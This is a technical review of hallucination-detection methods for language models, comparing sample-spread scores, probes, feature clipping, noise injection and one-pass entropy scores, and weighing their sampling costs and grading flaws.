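*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) finds a subspace without labels, then trains a supervised probe on it. The method decomposes the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final hidden state into a score for each token. Directions with small singular values in this matrix have almost no effect on the next token. Hu and colleagues suppose that these directions hold traces of the model's reasoning, and keep the weakest 5% or so. A two-layer network, trained on generated answers marked right or wrong against references, scores each token from the projection of its hidden state onto these directions. The highest token score becomes the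 score of the answer. Because the directions come from the model's weights, HARP avoids the problem of finding them in a pool of answers that vary more in subject than in truth.

HARP, by Hu and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.885 on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, against 0.758 with the same number of directions picked at random from the same decomposition. Its larger reported lead over HaloScope, which scored 0.706, is less certain. HARP's figures for HaloScope and five other detectors on this model are identical to those of Park and colleagues on all three datasets the two papers share, even though the test sets differ. Park and colleagues test on a random quarter of the questions, while Hu and colleagues test on a quarter of the questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, plus all those it never got right.

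## When does agreement between samples mislead?

Detectors that measure spread treat agreement between samples as a sign that the answer is right, so they can miss an error that the model repeats in every sample. Two questions put to Mistral-7B in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* show this. The first asked whom an official named Frick removed from the police force, according to a passage of text. The model answered "the corrupt" in every sample, but the reference answer is anyone he suspected of being a republican. The second asked what percentage of the world's population died in the Second World War, and the model correctly answered "3%" in every sample. Both sets of answers have an effective rank of 1.00, the lowest possible value.

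A better formula for spread would not help, because any such score depends only on how the samples differ from one another. If all ten samples have the same embedding *z*, every difference is zero, whatever *z* is and whether or not the answer is true. Any evidence about truth must then come from *z* itself, which a supervised probe uses as input but a spread score does not. EigenScore has the same limitation in practice, as the repeated answer "the detroit red wings" showed.

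### A ceiling on the AUROC

These ties limit how well a detector can do. Suppose a share *s* of a model's wrong answers are self-consistent errors, and the model repeats a share *c* of its right answers in every sample. At best, a score based only on differences in meaning ranks every inconsistent error above every right answer. The self-consistent errors tie with the repeated right answers, which counts as half, and rank below all the other right answers. Therefore

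AUROC ≤ (1 − *s*) + *sc*/2

If a quarter of the errors are self-consistent and the model repeats 80% of its right answers, the detector's ceiling is 0.85. If half of the errors are self-consistent, the ceiling falls to 0.70. If all of them are, the ceiling is *c*/2, where *c* is the share of right answers the model repeats, so the detector can do no better than chance and will usually do worse.

### How often models repeat their errors

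Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and SciQ in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors, which reduces the share that any detector based on spread can catch. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not extend to current ones.

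The boundary between the two kinds of error is not sharp. If each of the 15 samples that decide the label has a 95% chance of repeating the wrong answer, all 15 will repeat it 46% of the time. At 99%, this rises to 86%. Part of the trend could therefore come from larger models putting more probability on their most likely answer, right or wrong, rather than from a change in what they represent as true.

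To see which detectors can catch these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models and the two datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
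|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.563 | 0.754 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.664 | 0.788 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Supervised probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.749 | 0.886 |
| Supervised probe, tested on the same dataset | 0.807 | 0.909 |

Among the detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones, where its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Most of those values are below 0.5, as the ceiling of *c*/2 predicts. Values slightly above 0.5 are possible if, for example, the ten samples used for the score are not among the 15 used to classify the error.

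Token probability does not depend on disagreement between samples, but it also did poorly. With Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.457, so the model tended to give its repeated errors a higher probability than its right answers. The probes did better, so the hidden states contain some evidence about whether a repeated answer is true, but this evidence is weaker than it is for inconsistent errors and carries over less well to a new dataset. Tan and colleagues did not test detectors trained on pseudo-labels, such as HaloScope, which could in principle catch a repeated error.

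### Checking the answer with a second model

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent one. Some of that difference must come from the Llama model being five times as large and knowing more, but the small overlap suggests that a second model could help detect these errors.

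Tan and colleagues therefore feed the question and the finished answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's hidden states. They combine its score with that of the original model's probe:

score = (1 − λ) *s*_original + λ *s*_verifier

λ is chosen on validation data. The verifier reads the answer once and generates no text. Averaged over the same models and datasets, it raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864 when training and testing used the same dataset, and from 0.749 to 0.828 when they used different ones.

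Much of the gain may come from the verifier's own knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the original model's hidden states contributed nothing. Small verifiers also helped, though less. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.813 alone and 0.845 combined with the original probe, which suggests a second model can add information even if it is smaller than the first.

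This remedy needs labeled answers to train both probes. Tan and colleagues cite earlier methods that measure agreement between samples from two models. These methods need no trained probe, but they take 10 to 20 extra generations per question and fail if both models share the misconception.

### Do myths vary less than true answers?

If wrong answers vary less than right ones, a spread score does worse than chance. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report an extreme case with Llama-3.3-70B. They drew ten completions per prompt, computed the variance of each hidden-state coordinate across the ten, and trained a logistic regression on those variances. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27. In a note to their results, they explain that myths the model states confidently have low variance, and that reversing the score gives 0.73.

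The explanation is plausible for a dataset built around misconceptions, because a myth often has a stock wording, while there are many ways to say that nothing in particular happens if you swallow a watermelon seed. But it does not fit the method well, because a logistic regression trained on labels should learn that low variance goes with myths and then score above 0.5. INSIDE, which also measures spread, had an AUROC of 0.59 on the same data, so its scores were not inverted.

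The experiment's split between training and test data could also produce such a low number. This version of TruthfulQA pairs 817 right answers with 817 wrong ones to the same questions, and the split balances the labels but may separate the pairs. If the ten completions depend only on the prompt, both answers in a pair have the same variances but opposite labels. A classifier that closely fits one answer in training will then mislabel the other in the test set.

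The same method scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, but the text of *PARALLAX* says that no method exceeded 0.57 there. This discrepancy makes the 0.27 score weak evidence that myths vary less than true answers. Tan and colleagues' results are a better guide to how spread scores perform on repeated errors, and they show a milder failure.

### Clipping extreme activations

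Chen and colleagues tried to make models less likely to repeat an error in the first place. They noticed that the next-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B produces many extreme values, and they suspected that these make the model overconfident. Feature clipping limits each value *h* in that layer to a range:

clip(*h*) = min(max(*h*, *h*_min), *h*_max)

The program keeps a memory bank, a rolling store of hidden states from 3,000 tokens. For each coordinate, it sets limits that exclude the top and bottom 0.2% of the stored values, about six at each end. It clips values to these limits while the model generates its samples, so clipping can change the answers as well as their embeddings. The idea comes from image classification and similar tasks, where researchers had limited activations to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

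To support the link between extreme values and overconfidence, Chen and colleagues give four examples of wrong answers, with the average number of extreme values for each. The samples were nearly identical for the two questions that averaged 15 and 13 extreme values, and varied for the two that averaged 2 and 3. Four selected cases cannot establish a general relationship.

Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 across two models and two datasets, but the gain depends on how the limits are set. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, limits from the memory bank raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804, while limits from the current input alone lowered it to 0.781. Limits computed in advance from a batch of inputs raised it to 0.799 on CoQA but lowered it from 0.759 to 0.753 on Natural Questions.

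These figures cover all errors together, so they don't show whether clipping catches more self-consistent ones. The only direct evidence is three questions for which Chen and colleagues print the samples before and after clipping:

| Question | Samples before clipping | Samples after clipping | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five wine-producing states | California in all ten | California 5, Washington 2, New York 2, Michigan 1 | −2.42 to −1.32 |
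| Player's character in *Assassin's Creed 4* | Edward Kenway in all ten | Edward Kenway 4, Connor 4, others 2 | −2.67 to −1.68 |
| Singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky" | Freddie Mercury in all ten | Freddie Mercury 9, Claire Torry 1 | −2.63 to −2.38 |

The detector flags scores above −1.74, so clipping made it flag the first two answers. Chen and colleagues count both as detected hallucinations. But the Kenway answer is correct, and its reference answer is faulty. The California answer is marked against the reference answer "Washington", but it is incomplete rather than false, because California is the leading wine-producing state. The detector still missed the one clear error, the Freddie Mercury answer. In these examples, clipping disrupted the model's correct knowledge more than its mistake.

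Clipping, like any other way of disturbing the model, improves detection only if it reduces agreement between samples more when the answer is wrong than when it is right. If it reduces agreement equally in both cases, the samples vary more but detection doesn't improve.

### Adding noise to the model

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, disturb the model in a different way, with a statistical argument for why it should help. Because ordinary sampling draws every answer from one fixed set of parameters, it cannot show whether a slightly different model, equally compatible with the training data, would have answered differently. Ideally, a detector would average over all such models:

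*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, ω) *p*(ω | *D*) dω

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *D* the training data and ω a possible set of parameters. Nobody can compute *p*(ω | *D*) for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues replace it with small random changes around the trained parameters.

For each sampled answer, the program draws a vector of random numbers between 0 and a maximum α and adds it to the activations of the feed-forward block (one of a layer's two main components) in roughly the top third of the layers. This has nearly the same effect as changing the block's bias terms, the constants it adds to its sums, so each answer comes from a slightly different model. The program uses the same vector for every token and every affected layer within an answer, then draws a new one for the next answer. Using separate noise in each layer worked less well, probably because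 some of it canceled out. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the AUROC for detecting hallucinations by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with separate noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with ten samples per question at temperature 0.5. They scored each question by the entropy over its distinct final answers and counted a hallucination when the majority answer was wrong. Adding noise raised the average AUROC by 0.046 on GSM8K, by 0.020 on multiple-choice commonsense questions, and by 0.011 on TriviaQA. They suggest that the first two datasets benefit more because the model reasons in several steps, which lets uncertainty build up.

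The gains from adding noise do not seem to come only from extra randomness. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B-chat, adding noise at temperature 0.8 improved detection, while raising the temperature to 1.0 without noise did not. Majority-vote accuracy went from 23.6% to 24.1% with the noise, so the answers did not get worse.

Noise improved EigenScore only slightly, raising its AUROC on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.777 to 0.782, while semantic entropy rose from 0.757 to 0.772. Choosing α also requires labeled validation data. When Liu and colleagues used one noise setting for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct across all datasets instead of choosing one for each, the AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.827 to 0.799, which was still above the 0.765 without noise.

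Shuffling the example questions in the prompt is simpler than adding noise and worked almost as well on factual questions. It raised the same model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.774 to 0.783, compared with 0.785 for noise and 0.792 for both together. Shuffling alone did not help on GSM8K.

Liu and colleagues do not report results for self-consistent errors separately either. Their statistical argument suggests that noise should expose some of these errors but not others. If an answer depends on weakly learned parameters, a small change to them may alter it. But if the training data repeats a misconception many times, every model that fits the data well will have learned it, so averaging over those models would still give the wrong answer.

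### Right answers that differ

Samples can also disagree when the model's answer is right. This may happen because the wording varies, the question has several right answers, or the model guessed correctly.

Differences in wording are the easiest source of error to recognize. When LLaMA-7B was asked whom the United States won its independence from, it answered "britain", "england" or "great britain". Perplexity, length-normalized entropy, lexical similarity and a version of SelfCheckGPT all wrongly flagged the answer. EigenScore did not, because three different strings are too few to exceed its threshold. But it did flag the answer to when the Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, even though nine of the ten samples gave 1969. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the reference answer is "from 1967 onwards", but the high score came from the samples' six different wordings, not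 from uncertainty about the date.

Hallucinations are harder to detect when a question has several right answers, because correct samples can differ. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* includes a question about which genes affect a patient's response to the drug warfarin, with a reference list of 12 genes and proteins. Llama-2-13b-chat correctly named VKORC1 and CYP2C9, but some samples reversed their order and others added a third gene, which gave an effective rank of 2.03. Another question asked which thyroid hormone analogs researchers have used in human studies. The model named two thyroid hormones instead of the reference answer, TRIAC, and the effective rank was 2.02, making this wrong answer look slightly less suspect than the correct one about warfarin.

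In principle, the problem can be much worse than in this example. There are 66 ways to choose two items from a list of 12. If a model had learned the whole list and gave two items at random each time, ten samples would all be right, and about half the time they would all be different. When they are all different, semantic entropy is at its maximum, because no answer implies any other.

A score that measures how much the sampled answers vary can't be used to tell whether they vary because the question is broad or because the model doesn't know. Yu and colleagues used the EigenScore formula to tell which of two prompts allows more good answers, and *Semantic Volume* also tests whether a question is ambiguous. Checking whether the answers contradict one another, as one version of SelfCheckGPT does, should help when the answers are compatible, such as two overlapping lists. It would help less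 when a question asks for one example, because a model that judges implication may treat two different right answers as a contradiction.

The score can be high for a correct answer if the model guessed it. When asked what became an official language of Canada in 1969, Llama-2-7b-chat answered "french", "Quebec" or "constitution", with an effective rank of 2.82. When asked where in the body the sphenoid bone is, it answered "head", "brain" or "skull", with an effective rank of 2.86. The answers chosen for grading were "french", which is right, and "brain", which is wrong. Both scores reflected the model's uncertainty. An evaluation based on correctness counts the high score for "french" as a mistake, although a user might want to know that the model was guessing.

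### Temperature sets how much disagreement there is

Whether samples agree also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers to each of two questions. At temperature 1, it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 on a question it knows and 0.60 on one where it is guessing. If each answer is a single token, changing the temperature changes the chance that two samples disagree as follows:

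| Temperature | Known answer | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.426 |
| 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.480 |
| 2.0 | 0.304 | 0.495 |

The guess and the known answer are easiest to tell apart at temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0. At 0.1, ten samples of the guess would all agree 84% of the time, so even the guess looks consistent. At 2.0, the known answer varies too, so a detector with only ten samples would often confuse the two.

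Measurements on Mistral-7B follow the same pattern. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* reports the average AUROC over four question sets at each temperature:

| Temperature | Best effective-rank variant | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.705 |
| 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.707 |
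| 2.0 | 0.644 | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.664 |

The effective-rank column shows the best of four choices of layers at each temperature, selected after seeing the results, which partly explains its small lead over EigenScore. The effect of temperature is much larger than the differences between the three measures of spread. Asking the model about its own answer gave almost the same result at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and was the best method at both extremes.

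Chen and colleagues also found that EigenScore and lexical similarity did much worse above temperature 1. They recommend temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0. The Mistral results suggest that the lower end of that range is too low, since EigenScore's AUROC was 0.12 lower at temperature 0.1 than at 0.5.

Temperature also changes which errors count as self-consistent. If a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and gives the remaining 0.1 to a single alternative, all 15 samples will repeat the error 21% of the time at that temperature and 83% of the time at 0.5, the temperature Tan and colleagues used. Raising the temperature would therefore make many self-consistent errors inconsistent. But a right answer with the same probability would become inconsistent just as often, so the detector still could not distinguish the two.

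## What does sampling cost, and can it be reduced?

If a user receives one answer and a detector draws ten more to compare, the model generates eleven answers instead of one. Generating the ten extra answers takes nearly all of the added time, so computing the score faster saves very little. Drawing fewer samples or sampling in advance saves much more.

### The score itself costs almost nothing

Chen and colleagues timed their method with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on an A100 GPU and found that feature clipping and EigenScore together added 0.06 seconds per question. Decomposing a table of ten embeddings with 4,096 numbers each takes roughly 10² × 4,096 operations, or about 400,000. By comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to generate a single token.

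*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* reports the total time per question with ten samples, averaged over three models and four question sets. EigenScore and effective rank both took 9.5 seconds, about as long as generating the answers without a detector. Length-normalized entropy took 9.6 seconds, asking the model about its own answer took 10.1, and semantic entropy took 11.7.

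Semantic entropy is slower because it uses a second model to check which answers imply each other. In the worst case, it checks every pair in both directions, which takes 90 checks for ten samples and 380 for twenty, so the number of checks grows with the square of *K*. Chen and colleagues found EigenScore about ten times as fast as detectors that use another large model to compare the answers, such as SelfCheckGPT.

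### Why ten answers take less than ten times as long

Chen and colleagues also note that generation time does not grow in proportion to the number of samples. One reason is that the samples share a prompt, which the model can process once and reuse. With a 2,000-token passage in the prompt and 100-token answers, the model processes 3,000 tokens for ten samples and 2,100 for a single answer. With a 20-token question and no passage, it processes 1,020 tokens for ten samples and 120 for one, so reusing the prompt reduces processing much less.

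The processor can also generate the samples together in a batch. For every new token, it has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An A100 takes about 9 milliseconds to read them, but less than 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Ten samples can share one reading, and their combined arithmetic takes only about half a millisecond.

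Batching shortens the wait, but the model still generates ten times as many tokens. On a busy server, the extra samples take up capacity that other users' requests would have used. Companies that sell access to a model also usually charge for each generated token.

The table compares a short answer with a long reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It assumes one delivered answer and ten extra samples, generated at 50 tokens per second and priced at $10 per million tokens.

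| | 100-token answer | 10,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens without the detector | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tokens with the detector | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| Price with the detector | $0.011 | $1.10 |
| Time, one answer after another | 22 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Time, all in one ideal batch | 2 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Working memory | 0.6 GB | 58 GB |

The last row is for a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. While it generates text, it stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token, or about 0.5 megabytes per token. Eleven long traces would not fit on the 48-gigabyte processor used in the effective-rank experiments, even without the model itself. Many newer models store a quarter as much or less, so a batch of long traces is feasible but still takes a lot of memory. A batch finishes only when its longest trace does, and reasoning traces can vary a lot in length.

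### What do more samples buy?

Effective rank generally improved with more samples, but not by much. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* gives these AUROCs, averaged over four question sets:

| Model | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.764 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.788 |

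Doubling the samples from 10 to 20 raised the AUROC by about 0.012 on average, but results for single datasets swung by much more than that. With Llama-2-13b-chat on TriviaQA, effective rank scored 0.741 with 10 samples, 0.776 with 15 and 0.744 with 20, and EigenScore also rose and then fell. It is unlikely that five extra samples would help that much and the next five would undo it, so something else probably varied between the runs, such as the questions or the graded answers.

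Chen and colleagues tried 5 to 40 samples with LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions. The detectors improved with more samples up to about 15, then leveled off. Chen and colleagues recommend 20 as the best balance of accuracy and computation, although their main experiments use 10.

Going below ten samples can reduce detection performance more. With ROUGE-L as the test of correctness, EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA with LLaMA-7B was 0.808 with ten samples and 0.757 with five. With LLaMA-13B, AUROC fell by only 0.006. The ten-sample and five-sample figures come from separate experiments, but the other settings were probably similar, because OPT-6.7B used ten samples in both and scored 0.775 each time.

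Each additional sample should help less than the one before. If a model gives an alternative answer 10% of the time, the chance of seeing that answer at least once is 41% with five samples, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Estimates of how often it appears improve even more slowly, because halving their typical error requires four times as many samples.

### Sampled scores against one-pass scores

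Perplexity requires only the answer that the user receives, so the ten extra samples are worth generating only if they help detect hallucinations better than perplexity does. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* compares one-pass and sampled detectors on 80 combinations of ten models and eight question sets. It also proposes a one-pass detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES).

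CES starts from the entropy of the model's probability distribution at each token, which is high when many different tokens could plausibly come next. It combines the mean entropy of the answer, *h*_mean, with the highest entropy at any token, *h*_max:

CES = √(*F*(*h*_mean) × *F*(*h*_max))

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of token entropies in a pool of earlier answers that are no higher than *x*. Suppose one five-token answer has an entropy of 0.5 at every token, and another has 0.1 at four tokens and 2.1 at the fifth, so both have a mean of 0.5. If 70% of the entropies in the pool are at most 0.5 and 98% are at most 2.1, the first answer scores 0.70 and the second 0.83. CES can therefore detect uncertainty about a single name or date that doesn't show up in the mean.

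The pool can consist of unchecked answers. Restricting it to answers that a judge model had marked correct made almost no difference. This is unsurprising because *F* never decreases as entropy rises, so changing the pool can't reverse how two answers rank by mean or by maximum. It only affects how the score weighs the mean against the maximum.

The table shows the AUROC averaged over the eight question sets for two of the models. Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups.

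| Detector | Samples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| CES, unlabeled pool | None | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.653 | 0.606 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy | 10 | 0.675 | 0.640 |

CES had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 80 combinations, but the paper's significance tests showed no reliable difference between CES and EigenScore, effective rank or semantic entropy. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, but one that needs ten times as much computation should have a visible advantage. Plain perplexity offers most of the same saving in computation as CES, and it came within 0.005 of CES on both models in the table.

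The comparison does not test the original EigenScore, because its version uses embeddings from a small sentence encoder rather than hidden states. It also uses the same answers to build the CES pool and to compute its AUROC, although this matters less when the pool has no labels.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger benefit from sampling on some datasets. On CoQA, EigenScore beat perplexity by 0.164 with LLaMA-2-7B and by 0.238 with Falcon-7B. On Natural Questions, it led by only 0.036 and 0.020. In the newer comparison, perplexity slightly beat EigenScore on CoQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.686 to 0.675. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two experiments use different models, embeddings and correctness labels, and EigenScore tends to look better when the labels are strict about wording.

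Asking the model whether its own answer is true is another low-compute alternative, since the reply can be a single token. In the effective-rank experiments, this method's average AUROC ranged from 0.678 to 0.729 across three models, and was lower than effective rank's on each.

### Drawing fewer samples

A detector can stop sampling early if the first few answers agree. To see what this saves, suppose a model knows the answer to 70% of questions and gives it with probability 0.95. On the other 30% it guesses, dividing its answers 60–40 between two alternatives. If the limit is ten samples, the results are as follows:

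| Rule | Average number of samples | Guesses whose samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Always draw ten | 10.0 | 0.6% |
| Stop if the first five agree | 7.2 | 8.8% |
| Stop if the first three agree | 5.2 | 28% |

Stopping after three matching answers nearly halves the amount of sampling, but more than a quarter of the guesses then look consistent. Always drawing three samples would miss just as many guesses, but continuing after a disagreement helps distinguish a real guess from a known answer with one stray sample.

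Stopping when answers *disagree* is safer for a detector that only checks whether any two samples conflict, because further samples cannot change the verdict once two do. In the example, this rule draws 6.6 samples on average and gives the same verdicts as drawing all ten. It doesn't suit EigenScore or semantic entropy, which also depend on the later answers.

Both rules save tokens but not necessarily time. Ten samples in one batch can finish almost as quickly as one, while a detector that checks three answers before sampling seven more must run two batches in sequence. Early stopping makes most sense when token count matters more than delay.

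A Bayesian estimate is meant to extract more information from a few samples. It starts with a prior, an assumption about how often the model guesses and how its guesses are distributed, and updates it after each sample. In the example, the prior probability that the model is guessing is 30%. If the first two samples agree, the probability falls to 20%, and if they disagree, it rises to 68%. Three matching samples lower it to 12%, and ten lower it to 0.4%.

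The accuracy of these figures depends on the prior. One could estimate the prior from a pool of unlabeled sampled answers, since it describes how answers vary and not whether they are true. But a prior fitted to trivia questions might be badly wrong for medical ones, and two or three samples provide little evidence to correct it.

Token probabilities can reduce the number of samples further. If the model assigns "1998" a probability of 0.6, we know without sampling again that another answer has a 0.4 chance of being worded differently. Sampling is still useful for finding out what the alternatives are. The remaining 0.4 might belong to "in 1998", which means the same thing, or to "2001", which is a different answer.

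### Moving the sampling into training

A semantic entropy probe requires sampling only during training. The training program samples several answers to each question, computes their semantic entropy, and fits a small classifier or regression to predict that entropy from the model's hidden states. Nobody has to check whether the answers are true. For a new question, the probe needs only one pass through the model.

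Training the probe on 2,000 questions with ten samples each requires 20,000 generated answers. A detector that draws ten samples for every new question generates as many after 2,000 questions, and beyond that point the probe requires less computation overall. But the probe also learns to reproduce the flaws of its training target, including the low scores that semantic entropy gives to self-consistent errors.

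Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested such a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. It took 89 milliseconds per prompt, but its AUROC was only 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.67 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. A second version that they built themselves scored 0.54 and 0.62. They do not report the accuracy of semantic entropy computed directly from samples, so these results do not show how much accuracy is lost by using the probe instead.

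Their sampling also has a problem. According to their appendix, all generation used temperature 0 to remove random variation. Ten samples would then be identical, so every question would have a semantic entropy of zero and the probe would have nothing to learn. If the appendix is accurate, neither the low scores for semantic entropy probes nor the reported accuracy of INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT is good evidence of how well those methods work.

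The timings are less affected by this. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured them on TruthfulQA with the hidden states already loaded:

| Detector | Time per prompt |
|---|---|
| Classifier on token-probability statistics | 2.1 ms |
| Semantic entropy probe | 89 ms |
| Supervised probe on one layer | 111 ms |
| MIND | 147 ms |
| HaloScope | 387 ms |
| Supervised probe on differences between four layers | 1,191 ms |

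HaloScope and MIND belong to this group because they need only one answer per question once trained. By contrast, INSIDE took about six hours per dataset. For a dataset of 500 prompts, that is 43 seconds per prompt, or nearly 400 times as long as the single-layer probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT needs about ten minutes of processor time per prompt.

These numbers are only rough. Six hours on each of the six datasets would total 36 hours, but the paper's estimate for the full evaluation of a 70-billion-parameter model is 18 to 24 hours. The probe timings also leave out the pass through the model that produces the hidden states. This is reasonable when the detector checks an answer as the model writes it, because the states already exist, but not for text from another source, which the model would have to process first. A linear probe on 8,192 numbers needs only 8,192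 multiplications, so most of its 111 milliseconds must be software overhead.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, measured a much smaller delay. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. They used a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to label whether the passage supported each answer, then trained five classifiers to predict these labels from LLaMA's hidden states, so the second model wasn't needed afterward.

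Generating an answer took 4.33 seconds on average, and the classifiers added between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, less than 0.2% of that time. On 5,000 held-out answers, the simplest classifier, which averages the hidden states over all layers and tokens, had an AUROC of 0.744. The best one, which processes the tokens within each layer and then compares the layers, reached 0.858.

This method replaces an outside check rather than a set of samples. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not compare it with EigenScore or semantic entropy, so we don't know whether it is more or less accurate than sampling. As with pseudo-labels, the classifiers can learn the judge's mistakes. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

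### Long answers and reasoning traces

Sampling takes the most compute for long answers, and it can be less informative for them. The *Entropy Distribution* comparison includes the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which models solve step by step in up to 256 tokens. On these problems, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.525 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.536 with GPT-4o mini, while perplexity's was 0.668 and 0.682. This is probably because two worked solutions seldom imply each other sentence by sentence, even when they end with the same number, so the second model classifies them as different answers.

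Comparing only the final answers, as Liu and colleagues did in their noise experiments, avoids this problem. But it does not reduce the computation needed for sampling, because the model still has to write out each solution to reach its final answer.

A program could instead generate one reasoning trace and sample only the conclusion several times. Ten 20-token conclusions would add 200 tokens to a 10,000-token trace, or 2%, while ten more full traces would add 100,000. But all ten conclusions would depend on the same reasoning, so if it contains a wrong step, they are likely to agree on the wrong result. The detector would then treat their agreement as evidence against hallucination.

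Hussain and Kantarcioglu included two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With ten extra generations per prompt, SelfCheckGPT had AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.533 on TruthfulQA and 0.524 and 0.635 on HaluBench. Its averages over all twelve models were similar, at 0.539 on TruthfulQA and 0.557 on HaluBench. The temperature setting makes this weak evidence about sampling, and the TruthfulQA answers were prepared texts rather than conclusions the models had reasoned to.

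Detectors that read hidden states avoid the extra generation, but some need a lot of storage for long traces. Salehmohamed and colleagues store the states of all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens, which takes about 25 megabytes per answer, and truncate longer answers. Storing the same states for a 10,000-token trace would take 2.6 gigabytes. A probe that reads only the last token's state at one layer needs 8 kilobytes for a trace of any length.

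## Do the reported results survive better tests?

Drawing extra samples is worthwhile only if a detector's AUROC reflects how well it finds false answers. That depends on the correctness labels, and most of the EigenScore results so far use labels based on word overlap or embedding similarity. *The Illusion of Progress* graded the same answers both by word overlap and with a judge model. EigenScore's AUROC was much lower with the judge's labels.

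In this experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, each model gave ten answers at temperature 1 for computing the scores and one at temperature 0.1 for grading. The experiment was run once with no examples in the prompt and once with five. The prompts did not include the passages that the SQuAD questions refer to, so the models had to answer without them.

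### How word overlap misgrades answers

The word-overlap labels come from ROUGE-L, usually in its F1 form. If an answer has *n* words, the reference has *r*, and the longest sequence they share in the same order has *L*, then

F1 = 2*L* / (*n* + *r*)

A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied that Jane Austen wrote it and it was published in 1813. The reply has 12 words and shares only one with the reference answer, "1813", so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. *The Illusion of Progress* counts anything below 0.3 as wrong, including this correct reply. At that cutoff, an answer that contains a one-word reference passes only if it has at most five words. Chen and colleagues required an F1 above 0.5, which lowers the limit to two words.

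The opposite mistake also happens. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it passes at 0.3 although the number is wrong.

To compare the two kinds of label with human judgment, three people each checked 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. They agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80). Precision below is the share of flagged answers that people marked wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged.

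| Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 |
| Judge model (GPT-4o mini) | 0.736 | 0.957 |

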